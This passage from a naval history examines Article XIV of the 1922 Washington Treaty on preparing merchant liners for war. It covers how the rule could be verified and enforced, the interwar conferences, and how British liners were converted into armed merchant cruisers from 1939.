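A government that built magazines into its liners during those last months of peace would have broken the Washington Treaty, but the treaty provided no inspectors to find out and no body to hear complaints. It required the United States to arrange a conference after eight years, but the purpose of that conference was to consider new technology.

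The powers had to tell one another about some ships. According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, each had to report which capital ships and aircraft carriers it was replacing, and the new ships' authorisation dates, keel-laying dates, displacement and main dimensions. A power building a warship for a country outside the treaty had to report when the contract was signed and when construction began. No such duty covered merchant ships or a power's own cruisers, so a company could launch a liner with gun positions without any government having to tell another.

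In July 1922 the MP Cecil L'Estrange Malone asked how anyone would know that Japan was really removing the guns, turrets and range-finders from its condemned battleships. According to Hansard, Leo Amery, the junior Admiralty minister in charge of the bill to carry out the treaty, replied that Britain relied on each power letting the others' naval attachés (officers posted to embassies) inspect work in private dockyards and elsewhere, and that otherwise the powers would "trust each other's honour". This arrangement was for battleships, the treaty's main subject, and nobody in the debate mentioned liners.

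Two other members wanted to go further and allow inspections. Walter Elliot suggested a joint inspection commission. He thought Britain might open its own dockyards first, so that it could later ask the same of countries it trusted less. Josiah Wedgwood, a designer of warships, said he would not object to French or even German experts going through British yards. Another MP ridiculed the idea of German inspectors, and Admiral Reginald Hall thought no responsible government would have risked a wider treaty while so few powers had signed. In his reply, Amery did not take up the inspection proposals.

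### What a rival could see

Much of an attaché's work was reading and conversation. Before the Washington conference, the head of American naval intelligence ordered attachés to collect local opinion about it, and his staff compiled figures on foreign naval spending, building programmes and warships, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation. The attaché in London, a former head of naval intelligence, posted press cuttings home.

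Press cuttings would have been more useful for liners than for warships, because shipping companies wanted publicity. Shipbuilding journals described new liners at length, often with deck plans and cross-sections, and the companies gave passengers plans of the cabins. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register in London, knew much more. These private bodies approve a ship's structural drawings, send surveyors to the yard during construction and rate the ship for insurers. Lloyd's published each ship's builder, dimensions, tonnage and engines, but not the detailed drawings, which would have shown how strong each deck was.

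A liner also spent part of every voyage in a foreign port, where pilots, customs officers and dockworkers came aboard. A foreign officer could buy a ticket and spend a week walking around the ship, which he could never have done on a rival's new cruiser.

What he could learn depended on the preparation.

| Preparation | Physical sign | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffened deck | Extra pillars and deeper beams under one part of the deck, perhaps thicker plating | Builders, surveyors and crew, and passengers where no panelling covered it |
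| Gun mounting | A steel pedestal, or a ring of heavy bolts to hold one | Anyone on the open deck, unless planking covered the bolts |
| Magazine | An insulated compartment low in the ship, with pipes for flooding it and a hoist or hatch above | Builders, surveyors and crew |
| Guns in store | None on the ship | The navy's own staff |
| Written conversion plans | None on the ship | The navy, and perhaps the builder and shipping company |

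Stored guns and written plans were the hardest preparations to find, but Article XIV allowed both. Searching a rival's depots and offices would have shown how quickly it could convert its liners, but could not have uncovered a breach. The clause prohibited only preparations aboard merchant ships, which regularly visited other countries, so in this respect it was easier to check than a ban on stockpiling guns would have been.

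Fixed mountings were the easiest breach to spot. A ring of bolts might have been the base for a crane, but an observer could check whether the ship had a crane there. He could also have identified the mounting from the size and spacing of the bolts, if his navy knew the type.

A magazine would have been better evidence, because the clause prohibited magazines for guns of any size. But passengers did not go into the holds, and a liner already had insulated rooms for frozen food and pipes for fighting fires, which could resemble parts of a magazine. The most suspicious arrangement would have been a compartment that the crew could flood from a deck above, with a hoist leading up to a strengthened part of the open deck. A foreign navy would probably have learned of it only if a shipyard worker or crew member talked.

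### An attaché aboard a liner

Suppose the American naval attaché in London visits a new British liner in Southampton in 1930. Near the stern he finds a wide, clear space with an open view on both sides. In the crew's quarters underneath, the pillars are closer together and the beams deeper than elsewhere. He concludes that the builders have stiffened the deck.

The ship's officers can tell an inspector that the steel supports mooring winches and cargo derricks. This is plausible, since a ship needs heavy machinery at the bow and stern, which are also good places for guns. To rule out this explanation, the inspector would have to know how much the machinery weighs and how much steel a similar ship without gun positions has there.

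Even if the attaché is sure that the steel is for guns, he has to show that they are larger than 6 inches. Because of its recoil and the weight of its mounting, an 8-inch gun needs a deck roughly three times as strong as a 6-inch gun does. Measuring the deck's strength might not settle the question, because builders make a structure stronger than its expected load requires. A deck five times as strong as a 6-inch gun needs would also be about 1.7 times as strong as an 8-inch gun needs, and the treaty gave no figure for a reasonable margin. The attaché also cannot see how thick the plating is under wooden planks, and the yard has no duty to show him its drawings.

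The purpose is just as hard to prove. The owners could say they wanted a stern gun for defence in wartime, which Article XIV did not restrict.

He can report to Washington that the liner could probably carry guns, but that he has found nothing unlawful. If his government complains, the British can reply that the decks were stiffened for 6-inch guns, which the treaty allows. The complaint would go no further unless someone found a magazine or a mounting. If the treaty had banned all stiffening for conversion, he would not have needed to estimate the calibre of gun the decks could carry, but he would still have needed to show what the steel was for.

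His report would be useful to naval planners whether or not the stiffening was lawful. With such reports on many ships, they could count the liners that Britain might use as cruisers.

### National laws and private shipyards

A treaty between governments did not by itself make it a crime for a private shipyard to fit a magazine in a merchant ship. According to Hansard (1922), Amery told the Commons that ordinary government action was enough for most of the naval treaties' provisions, but the exceptions needed a law.

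Britain implemented the treaty through the Treaties of Washington Act 1922 (Irish Statute Book, 2026). The main clause of the bill, printed in Hansard (1922), required an Admiralty licence to build a warship or to alter, arm or equip any ship to "adapt her for use as a vessel of war". Applicants had to submit any designs the Admiralty asked for. The Admiralty could issue warrants for inspectors to enter any shipyard, ask questions about a ship and search it. It could refuse a licence only to keep Britain within the treaty. Company directors who knew of an offence were also liable, but the maximum fine was only £100.

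These inspectors could have obtained the evidence the attaché lacked, including the drawings. Wedgwood said that ten or fifteen years earlier the arms firms would have been outraged and accused the Admiralty of passing one company's secrets to another.

The law had two weaknesses as a check on Article XIV. First, its wording was narrower than the treaty's. Article XIV banned "preparations", but the law covered work that adapted a ship for use in war, and a shipyard could argue that a liner with a magazine but no guns was not yet adapted. Second, the bill left the Admiralty to settle such disputes, and its decision was final.

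The more serious weakness was that the law relied on the Admiralty for enforcement. The Admiralty was the department most likely to want liners ready for war, and before 1914 it had paid companies to strengthen them. It could be relied on to stop a shipyard from secretly building a cruiser for a foreign customer, but it had much less reason to search a liner for an ammunition magazine that it had itself requested. Elliot complained that the law left so much to a single department without review by Parliament. The law also gave foreign governments no right to ask for an inspection or see the results.

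The MP Joseph Kenworthy wanted the licences to cover equipment "suitable only for use in a vessel of war" as well. He argued that there was little point in controlling ships if firms could make unlimited shells and torpedoes. The chairman refused to allow the amendment because the treaty contained no such rule. The law therefore had the same gap as Article XIV, and firms could keep making guns for storage ashore.

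India passed a similar law, *The Indian Naval Armament Act, 1923*, which came into force that November. Magistrates, military officers and senior customs or police officers could seize an unlawfully armed or altered ship, and could enter shipyards by day or night to search for one. A court could be lenient with an owner who was not to blame, but the ship could not be released until the government was satisfied that the unlawful work had been undone. This was a sensible remedy for a forbidden magazine or mounting, since removing it would bring the ship back into compliance with the treaty.

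It is unclear whether the United States, France, Italy or Japan passed an equivalent. In July 1922 Amery believed that the Americans still needed some minor legislation. France and Italy had ratification bills in committee, and he expected Japan to ratify almost at once. Ratifying the treaty bound a government but did not necessarily give it power over private shipyards.

American officials examined the plans of many merchant ships to make sure they could be converted cheaply for naval use. The U.S. Naval Institute's *New American Merchant Marine* (1930) reports that shipping lines with government contracts had to build 68 new ships, and that the Secretary of the Navy approved the plans with "economical conversion into auxiliary naval vessels" in mind. Under the Merchant Marine Act of 1936, in the later text at GovInfo, plans go to the Navy Department so that it can suggest changes to make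 conversion quicker and cheaper. This did not necessarily conflict with Article XIV, because naval auxiliaries include troop transports and supply ships, and preparing a liner to carry soldiers was lawful. But the officials who could have checked the plans for forbidden work had instructions to make the ships more useful in war.

### The control commission in Germany

The Allies had already imposed much stricter checks on Germany. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles required Germany to disarm a list of its auxiliary cruisers and fleet auxiliaries and treat them as merchant ships again. A naval control commission of Allied officers supervised the treaty's naval terms. It could send staff anywhere in Germany, visit shipyards, and demand the designs of warships and details of their guns. Germany had to help the inspectors and pay their costs.

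With such powers, an inspector could have taken the attaché's question about the deck to the builder and asked for the calculations. But the commission's main task was to supervise disarmament measures with deadlines. It could watch workers cut up a submarine and record that the job was done. Checking Article XIV would have meant inspecting merchant ships for as long as the treaty lasted, because a yard could add a magazine during any refit.

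Even these powers did not end the suspicion. Elliot told the Commons in 1922 that the French still believed Germany had hidden arms depots and secret factories, despite the presence of Allied inspectors. Some evasion took place beyond the inspectors' reach. In 1922 German shipbuilders, with the navy's support, set up an office in the Netherlands to go on designing submarines, which Versailles had forbidden Germany to build.

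The five Washington powers were also unlikely to accept such inspections themselves. Germany had no choice because it had lost a war, whereas the five powers had negotiated as recent allies. Elliot tried to get around this difficulty by suggesting that Britain volunteer for inspection.

### The League of Nations drafts

The League of Nations tried to design a system that governments would accept voluntarily. In December 1930, its commission preparing for a world disarmament conference finished the *Draft Convention* (1930). Article 19 repeated the Washington rule on merchant ships, but with a gun limit of 6.1 inches instead of 6. Japan, whose navy minister had raised the subject at Washington, entered a reservation to the article.

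Article 35 of the draft added a requirement that each government give the League the name and tonnage of every vessel built "in accordance with Article 19", which presumably meant every merchant ship with a deck stiffened for guns. Governments had two months after ratification to list existing ships, and had to report new ones when they were completed.

This would have made the attaché's work at Southampton much easier, because he could have looked for the liner's name on the list. If it was missing, the British could not have ended the matter by saying that the stiffening was for 6-inch guns, since they would have been admitting that they had failed to report the ship. He would still have had to rule out that the stiffening was for winches and derricks, but he would not have had to estimate the calibre of the guns it could support.

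The draft would also have created a Permanent Disarmament Commission to hear complaints. Its members would not represent their governments, and it would publish a report at least once a year on how the parties were keeping the agreement, using information from governments and any other responsible source. If one party accused another, the commission would hear the accused government and publish its findings, without counting the votes of members appointed by the governments in dispute. But it would have had no inspectors, so it would have had to decide the Southampton case from the two governments' statements and whatever evidence others sent it.

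The next draft provided for inspectors. In July 1934 a committee of the disarmament conference adopted articles on the manufacture and trade of arms, based on an American proposal and printed in the League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934). Each government would take full responsibility for arms production on its territory, in both private and state factories, and manufacturers would need a licence. Governments would send the Permanent Disarmament Commission copies of the licences, lists of orders, and yearly totals for production, imports and exports. The commission would also carry out "permanent and automatic inspections", so inspectors could visit a factory without anyone first making an accusation.

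The French delegate, Aubert, wanted stricter checks on items that had civilian as well as military uses. For warships, which were obviously military, he thought construction dates, tonnage and gun calibre might be enough, with occasional inspections. For aircraft, explosives and chemicals, he wanted closer supervision, with inspectors permanently on site. He did not mention merchant ships, but by his reasoning a liner that could become a cruiser would need the same supervision as aircraft and chemicals.

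Aubert also wanted inspectors to see "stores accounts", the warehouse records of materials and finished goods entering and leaving a factory. For armed liners, these could have been the most useful records. A liner without guns was not a weapon, so the 1934 articles would probably not have covered her stiffened deck. They would have covered new 6-inch guns, which a navy could lawfully store under Article XIV. A rival could have compared the number of strengthened ships on the 1930 list with the number of guns in the 1934 production records. Forty strengthened liners would have been much less worrying with a handful of spare guns than with three hundred.

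The 1934 draft exempted companies' manufacturing processes, trade secrets and financial administration from inspection, which would have weakened these checks. A shipyard, for example, might have claimed that its structural drawings were trade secrets. The Swiss delegate worried that even reporting orders would help commercial spies. The British and Swiss delegates welcomed the articles without committing their governments to them, and the Japanese delegate promised only to forward them to Tokyo.

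The disarmament conference never agreed on a convention, so neither the list of ships nor the inspections came into force.

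## What did the five powers do under the rule between 1922 and 1936?

No breach of Article XIV by any of the five powers is known. This is limited evidence of compliance, because no government had to report on its merchant ships and nobody had the right to inspect them. The evidence of what the powers did comes from parliamentary answers, shipping laws, naval journals and the later histories of particular ships.

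Guns fitted to a liner in 1939 do not by themselves show that she was prepared for them in peacetime. She may have had stiffened decks since her launch, or a dockyard may have added the steel when it mounted the guns.

### What each power did

Britain had the most suitable ships and the longest experience of preparing them. In 1919 the Cabinet stopped requiring owners to strengthen new ships, so any stiffening in the treaty years probably depended on agreement with the companies. The best evidence that stiffening continued is the Admiralty's answer to the Commons in 1938 that stiffened decks were not unusual in modern merchant ships. Many ships that were modern in 1938 had been built while Article XIV was in force.

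Evidence for particular British liners is much thinner. The *Jervis Bay* entered service in 1922, the *Rawalpindi* in 1925 and the *Carnarvon Castle* in 1926, and in 1939 the navy turned all three into armed merchant cruisers with 6-inch guns. That was the largest calibre the clause had allowed shipyards to prepare for, but it was also the calibre the navy had in store. Most of the guns were old, some made around 1900, and came from warships that the navy had scrapped or rearmed. The Admiralty must have kept many of them ashore through the treaty years, as Article XIV permitted.

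American practice is better documented because Congress paid for it openly. The mail act of 1891 called for ships that could become cruisers, but by 1930 the Secretary of the Navy was approving plans for naval auxiliaries more broadly, including troopships. The change was consistent with Article XIV but may have had nothing to do with it, since the Americans had sent some two million soldiers to France and had their own reasons to want troopships. The *Manhattan* (1932) and the *Washington* (1933), the largest liners built in American yards in these years, both became navy transports in the Second World War rather than cruisers.

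The US Navy also planned to train merchant officers for war. TIME's *Army & Navy* (1927) describes a reserve of these officers that the Navy Department was about to try out on ships running between New York and San Francisco. Each ship's officers would train together in naval methods so that they could transfer as a unit to command a fighting ship. Congress had agreed in principle to pay each officer one-twelfth of the yearly salary of his wartime rank, or $250 for a lieutenant commander, but had not yet voted the money. Article XIV did not restrict this, although such training would have made conversion faster, since the Hague rules of 1907 required a converted ship to have a commissioned commander.

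For the other three powers, there is little evidence beyond the ships themselves. Japan's fast cargo liner *Kiyosumi Maru* (1934) became an armed merchant cruiser in 1941. France used the *El Kantara*, *El Mansour* and *El Djezaïr*, fast liners built in the early 1930s for the Algerian route, as auxiliary cruisers in 1939 and 1940. Italy did the same with small motor liners from around 1930, such as the *Città di Napoli*. None of these ships is known to have had a magazine or gun mountings in peacetime.

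At the time of the 1930 London naval conference, the MP Basil Peto asked the minister in charge of the navy whether the delegates had dealt with the arming of merchant ships. He also asked what the minister would do if he received evidence that "some European countries" were preparing to arm them. Peto named no country or ship, so his questions, recorded in Hansard's *London Naval Conference*, show little more than one MP's worry.

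| Conduct, 1922–36 | Power | Under Article XIV |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffening decks for guns of up to 6 inches | Britain, and probably the others | Allowed |
| Keeping guns in naval stores | Britain | Allowed |
| Training merchant officers to take over warships | United States (planned) | Allowed |
| Naval approval of merchant ships' plans | United States | Allowed for troopships and supply ships; doubtful if it led to fittings for guns beyond stiffened decks |
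| Magazines, fixed gun mountings, or decks stiffened for larger guns | None known | Forbidden |

### The American complaint about British liners

American officers objected to how much Article XIV left unrestricted, though they did not accuse Britain of breaking it. The General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, held that equal navies would not give the two countries equal power at sea, because Britain also had bases all over the world and a far larger merchant fleet. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, reports the Board's estimate that Britain had five times as many large ships that could become cruisers.

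In 1925 the Board used this as an argument against any further treaty. It reasoned that a limit on cruisers would make everything outside the limit more valuable, and most of that was British. Hughes had applied the same reasoning to battleships in 1921. By 1927 the Board had come to accept a cruiser treaty, provided that Britain and the United States had the same total.

President Coolidge then invited the other four Washington powers to a conference at Geneva, which opened on 20 June 1927. France and Italy refused to take part and sent only observers, so the argument over liners was between Britain and the United States, with Japan also attending. The Americans proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and the British, and 150,000 to 180,000 tons for Japan. The British wanted 70 or more cruisers, which Admiral Hilary Jones, the American naval delegate, calculated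 would total about 600,000 tons.

The British also wanted to divide cruisers into two types, strictly limiting the large type, which had a tonnage of 10,000 and 8-inch guns, and restricting later cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. A cruiser with 8-inch guns could outrange any liner that a shipyard had lawfully prepared. If the standard cruiser had 6-inch guns, it would lose that advantage, and a country with many liners would have a second fleet with guns of the same calibre as everyone's cruisers.

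The U.S. Naval Institute's review of the month's events, *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), put that second fleet at "forty or more" British liners and other large merchant ships that could take 6-inch guns, and observed that the British proposals would make them more valuable. Forty ships would have been nearly as many as the 45 cruisers the Admiralty wanted for protecting trade. If the General Board's ratio of five to one applied to the same class of ship, the United States had about eight.

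Neither estimate sets a minimum speed. A count of every ship with room for a 6-inch gun would include many that could neither catch a cruiser nor escape from one. The new cruisers could do more than 30 knots, while the *Rawalpindi* could do about 17. TIME's example, the *Mauretania*, could do about 26, but she was exceptional.

Before the Geneva conference opened, a press cable of 18 June (*American Proposals*, Papers Past) reported that the Americans would resist a 6-inch limit on cruiser guns because guns of that size suited merchant ships. According to TIME, statements by the American experts at Geneva made the public aware of the problem.

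### The British reply

The Admiralty also based its claims on the merchant fleet, but it counted merchant ships as ships that needed protection. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) prints its calculation. Each power would have five cruisers to work with the fleet for every three battleships. The number of cruisers for protecting trade would depend on how much merchant shipping each power had at sea, using the figures for 1 April 1926, with the British requirement fixed at 45.

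| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers for the fleet | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Merchant shipping at sea (billion ton-miles) | 27.2 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| Cruisers for protecting trade | 45 | 22 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 47 | 21 |

The Admiralty expected about 12 of its 45 trade cruisers to be refuelling or under repair at any time. The other 33 would have to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or roughly one ship for every 2,400 miles.

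The British treated a liner as a ship that cruisers had to protect, and the Americans treated her as a potential cruiser. Both were right, but neither side's calculations allowed for the fact that she could not be a merchant ship and a cruiser at the same time. Once the navy took her over, she no longer needed protection as a merchant ship, and she no longer carried cargo or passengers.

Lord Jellicoe, a New Zealand delegate who had commanded the British battle fleet at Jutland, told the conference at length how hard it had been to hunt down German raiders in the war. Several of those raiders were converted merchant ships, so his speech showed how much harm such conversions could do. He also denied that Britain wanted cruisers with 6-inch guns for the sake of its liners.

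The American suspicion persisted after the denial, and in January 1928 Bower (1928) wrote to The Spectator to answer a correspondent who had repeated it. He argued that armed liners made poor warships because they were large targets, full of woodwork and other flammable material. Converting one properly would mean rebuilding her inside, which would "destroy a valuable transport or mail steamer to get a bad cruiser". Smaller converted ships like the German *Möwe* and *Wolf* were good at sinking merchant ships, but Britain needed ships to protect trade. Britain preferred the 6-inch cruiser because it cost less than half as much as an 8-inch cruiser, which cost about £2 million.

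Bower was largely right about fighting, as the *Carmania*'s costly victory in 1914 had shown. His argument was weaker on patrol work, because he conceded that lightly armed merchant ships could stop and search other vessels. A blockade consists mostly of such work, and the British had used armed liners for it in the northern approaches to Germany from 1914. American ships were among those stopped while the United States was neutral, until 1917. A critic writing in 1928 for the U.S. Naval Institute expected that in the next war the size of the American navy would decide how far the warring countries respected American trade. An officer who agreed had reason to worry about forty ships that could stop a freighter, even if none of them could fight a cruiser.

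Britain's own shipbuilding also weakened the cost argument. Hall points out that between 1922 and 1927 Britain had laid down 14 cruisers, all with 8-inch guns and 13 of them of the full 10,000 tons. Hall also doubts that a 6-inch cruiser was the right answer to raiders, since a converted merchant ship could carry 6-inch guns too, leaving the cruiser with no clear advantage. American suspicion of a British plan to exploit the liners was therefore understandable, but the evidence better fits the simpler explanation that the British wanted a lot of cruisers and could not afford large ones.

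In 1929 Jones advised President Hoover on how to compare the two types of cruiser, and valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. According to Braisted, he reasoned that crews could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster, and that it was just as effective at normal battle ranges. If so, the guns on a converted liner were nearly as good as a heavy cruiser's, which supports the worry about liners. It also makes the Americans' insistence on 8-inch guns two years earlier harder to explain. Their other reason was that the US Navy had few overseas bases and wanted large ships that could cross the Pacific.

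### Did the liners wreck the Geneva conference?

The Geneva naval conference broke up on 4 August 1927. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, concludes that the main cause, though not the only one, was the dispute over equal numbers of cruisers.

The telegrams from Geneva support this. On 19 July Hugh Gibson, the head of the American delegation, asked Washington to tell the British that the United States would insist on two points, a low total tonnage only slightly above what Britain had in service and under construction, and freedom to build cruisers large enough for effective 8-inch guns. He did not mention merchant ships. When the talks failed, Frank Kellogg, the Secretary of State, blamed the size of the British cruiser programme, according to a cable at the National Library of New Zealand.

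The liners mattered more for Gibson's second point than for his first, because they gave the Americans another reason to refuse 6-inch guns, in addition to the range their ships needed. However, *Thorny Problem*, on Papers Past, reports that Jones told a questioner America was willing to see cruiser guns reduced to 6 inches. Gibson's telegram is better evidence of what the delegation would accept.

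The Americans eventually went up to 400,000 tons in total, while the British claimed about 600,000, and a stricter rule on liners would not have closed that gap. In Hall's account, none of the three powers opened by proposing to count merchant ships towards a cruiser total or to tighten Article XIV. Such a proposal would have been awkward for the Americans, since under their own law the government paid companies to build ships that the navy could use.

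After Geneva, the United States expanded its cruiser programme. By February 1929 it had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, 23 of them with 8-inch guns. Congress had also passed a merchant marine act in 1928 that lent companies money for new ships and paid them generously to carry mail. The critic of 1928 defended the government's own loss-making merchant fleet, arguing that sea power meant merchant ships and warships together.

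### What the 1930 London treaty did about it

The next attempt at a cruiser treaty succeeded, in London in April 1930. The text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, has no clause on preparing merchant ships for war, so it left Article XIV unchanged. The article still applied to all five powers because the Washington Treaty was still in force.

The cruiser limits bound only the United States, the British Empire and Japan. Britain accepted 339,000 tons, a little over half of what Jones had calculated in 1927, and the United States accepted 323,500. The United States got 180,000 tons of cruisers with the larger guns, against 146,800 for Britain. The powers reached this agreement even though Britain kept all its liners, which is good evidence that the liners had not been the real obstacle at Geneva.

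The treaty set tests for naval vessels that support the fleet but are not fighting ships, a type the Washington Treaty had left vague. Such a vessel stayed outside the limits only if it met several conditions, including having no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, and a designed speed of no more than 20 knots. If a navy had taken over a fast liner in peacetime and given her eight 6-inch guns, she would have failed the tests for number of guns and speed, and would have counted as a cruiser. The tests did not apply to a liner still in her owners' service, however well prepared she was for war.

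The London treaty also divided cruisers into heavy and light at a gun caliber of 6.1 inches, and the rule on merchant ships soon used the same figure.

### From 6 to 6.1 inches

| Text | Largest gun for which decks could be stiffened | Who was bound | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, 1922 | 6 inches (152 mm) | All five powers | August 1923 to December 1936 |
| London treaty, 1930 | No clause | – | – |
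| League draft convention, 1930 | 6.1 inches (155 mm) | Nobody | Never |
| London treaty, 1936 | 6.1 inches (155 mm) | United States, British Empire and France at first | From July 1937 |

The League draft and the 1936 treaty otherwise kept the 1922 wording almost unchanged. Neither defined "preparations" or "merchant ships", added magazines or mountings to the exception, or extended the ban to guns stored ashore.

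The extra tenth of an inch came from metric guns. The French navy used a 155-millimetre gun, which is 6.1 inches, and had put it on three light cruisers in the 1920s. A limit of exactly 6 inches would have classed those ships with the heavy cruisers. When the drafters of the League convention met a few months after the London conference, the conference's figure was the obvious one to use for merchant ships as well. This explanation is inferred from the dates and the guns, but it is hard to think of another. The change made little difference to how strong a deck had to be, because a shell of the same shape is about 5 per cent heavier at 6.1 inches than at 6, and the recoil is larger in about the same proportion.

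The gap between the gun limits for liners and cruisers changed much more. In 1922 the two limits had been 2 inches apart. Under the treaty of 1936, the parties agreed not to build any more cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches until 1943, so a new cruiser and a prepared liner could have guns of the same calibre, as the American navy had feared in 1927. The cruiser would still have had armour, speed and proper fire control, and existing heavy cruisers remained in service, but the Americans had lost a margin they had once fought for. Norman H. Davis, who had led the American delegation at the conference, told a Senate committee in May 1936 that the United States objected to nothing in the new treaty (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

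Davis had also considered a much stricter rule. In February 1936 the State Department, worried about keeping the United States out of a future war, raised the question of armed merchant ships with him and suggested closing neutral ports to them. Davis replied that an agreement among the naval powers not to arm merchant ships might be easier, because fewer countries would have to agree. But he thought it could work only if every power with submarines accepted the London rules on attacking merchant ships, all countries banned air attacks on them, and the promise lapsed as soon as anyone broke either rule.

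He did not expect this to succeed. Countries regarded self-defence as an "immemorial and inherent right" of merchant ships, and he feared that the British in particular would react badly. He also thought it very unlikely that any power would give up anti-aircraft guns on its merchant ships. The negotiators of 1922 had not had to think much about bombers, but by 1936 bombers gave every shipowner a legitimate reason to want guns on deck. Davis's proposal concerned defensive arming in wartime, which Article XIV had never restricted and the treaty signed that March did not restrict either.

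### What lapsed at the end of 1936

The Washington Treaty ended on 31 December 1936 without a successor that all five powers accepted. Japan wanted the same upper limit for every navy, and it left the London conference in early 1936 when the other powers refused to negotiate on that basis. Neither Japan nor Italy signed the treaty that the conference produced.

The limits on total tonnage, the ratios between the navies, the freeze on fortifications in the Pacific and Article XIV all lapsed for all five powers. The replacement for Article XIV came into force for the United States, Britain and France on 29 July 1937, so for almost seven months none of the five powers was under any treaty rule about preparing merchant ships. The gap probably made no difference to the Admiralty, whose growing reserve of guns would have been lawful under the old rule too.

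One part of the 1930 treaty did not lapse, because the powers had agreed it would have no end date. It required submarines attacking merchant vessels to follow rules similar to those Elihu Root had proposed in 1921, and it still did not define a merchant ship.

Italy joined the 1936 treaty late in 1938, and Japan never did. Japan laid down the liners that became the aircraft carriers *Hiyo* and *Junyo* in 1939, when no naval treaty bound it. The government had subsidised them, and the navy had helped design them for conversion. While Italy was outside the rules, it built ships closer to what the drafters of Article XIV had in mind. In 1937 and 1938 Italian yards completed four fast banana carriers, *RAMB I* to *RAMB IV*, designed to become auxiliary cruisers with four 4.7-inch guns each. Article XIV would have allowed stiffened decks for guns of that size, but not mountings or magazines built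 into the ships.

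## What did wartime conversions show about the rule?

The Admiralty requisitioned the liners *Rawalpindi*, *Jervis Bay* and *Cheshire* in the last days of August 1939, while the London treaty of 1936 still barred preparing merchant ships for war in peacetime, except by stiffening their decks. Britain declared war on 3 September, so the overlap was short, and no other party is known to have objected.

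Britain could have answered an objection by arguing that a ship in the navy's hands was no longer a merchant ship. But large armed liners could also break the treaty's limits on warships, as they could have under the Washington Treaty, unless they counted as auxiliary vessels. The tests for auxiliaries in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* were looser than those of 1930, allowing up to eight guns above 3 inches and a designed speed of up to 28 knots. The usual British conversion had eight 6-inch guns, two 3-inch guns and a speed of about 17 knots. It failed only the requirement that an auxiliary serve "in some other way than as fighting ships". Once at war, Britain could suspend these obligations, as the Washington Treaty had also allowed.

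### The British armed merchant cruisers

Counts of these ships differ. Ahoy, a naval history site, gives a wartime total of 57. The naval blog Last Stand on Zombie Island counts 41 in the Royal Navy, three more in the Australian navy and three in the Canadian. Part of the difference may come from ships that served briefly or in several roles.

According to the blog, 629 of the navy's old 6-inch guns were in storage in 1939. At eight guns per ship, that was enough for 78 liners, more than Britain converted on either count. The government had publicly acknowledged the stock in July 1937, when Lord Lloyd asked the House of Lords whether British ships caught far from home at the outbreak of war would find guns waiting for them. Earl Stanhope answered for the government that the Admiralty had held a very large number of 6-inch guns for merchant ships ten years earlier and had since added many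 more (Hansard 1937). He believed it had also arranged to distribute them to naval stations around the world. He said the treaty permitted this because it was "entirely limited to what happens in ships".

Lloyd had assumed that merchant ships could have gun mountings in peacetime. Stanhope corrected him only indirectly, by saying that the treaty allowed nothing but stiffening.

The shipyards therefore had to do the rest of the work after the navy took the ships. *Luxury Liner*, a British Official Wireless press report of 14 October 1939, describes a 15,000-ton ship partway through conversion. Workers had divided the first-class dining saloon into two officers' messes and put shell racks on a deck still marked for quoits. They had also turned the forward and aft cargo holds into magazines, a change the clause would have forbidden before the war.

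The work went quickly. The navy took the *Rawalpindi* on 26 August, and by 19 October she was patrolling the Denmark Strait, where she stopped the German tanker *Gonzenheim*. Her sister ship, the *Ranpura*, took longer. The navy acquired her in September and commissioned her in December.

Many of the converted liners joined the Northern Patrol, which watched the waters between Scotland and Greenland for ships trading with Germany. Others escorted convoys. In both jobs they could meet warships they had little chance of beating. On 23 November 1939 the *Rawalpindi* met the battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, each with nine 11-inch guns. She scored one hit, but the Germans wrecked her in about 40 minutes, and 238 of her crew died.

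The *Jervis Bay*, with seven 6-inch guns, was the only escort of a convoy of 37 ships when the *Admiral Scheer* attacked on 5 November 1940. Its captain steered straight for the German ship, whose six 11-inch guns far outranged his own, while the convoy scattered. The *Scheer* sank the *Jervis Bay* and five merchant ships before losing the rest in the dark. The *Jervis Bay* was badly outclassed as a warship, but it probably saved most of the convoy.

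Submarines did far more damage than these two famous fights. Navypedia, a reference site on warships, counts 15 armed merchant cruisers lost between 1939 and 1941, ten of them to German submarines and only three to surface ships. The liners were large, slow targets, but they were hard to sink. The *Forfar* took five torpedoes, the *Salopian* six and the *Patroclus* seven. According to Navypedia, the Admiralty concluded that using such large ships as cruisers had been a mistake and that they would be much more valuable carrying troops. From mid-1940 the German submarine command also rated troopships as more important targets than armed merchant cruisers. The Admiralty began turning the survivors into transports in 1941 and had mostly finished by 1943.

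Naval writers had expected much of this. An October 1934 article in *Marine Review* (digitised by Maritime History of the Great Lakes) argued that the naval treaties had widened the gap between merchant ships and warships, because limits on the size and number of warships had led navies to put more effort into the quality of each one. It said a liner with a few guns on her decks might still relieve real cruisers of "some detached duties", but would be "almost valueless" in a fleet action. The article was right about the fighting, and the Northern Patrol's work was the kind of detached duty it had allowed for.

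The article also argued that the treaties had made merchant ships more useful to navies in other roles. Submarines, destroyers and aircraft, which a country could build quickly once war began, all needed supply and repair ships. Britain's decision to turn its armed liners into transports fits this view.

### Germany and the *Kormoran*

Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty. Its June 1935 naval agreement with Britain, printed in NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), limited its fleet to 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies and did not mention merchant ships.

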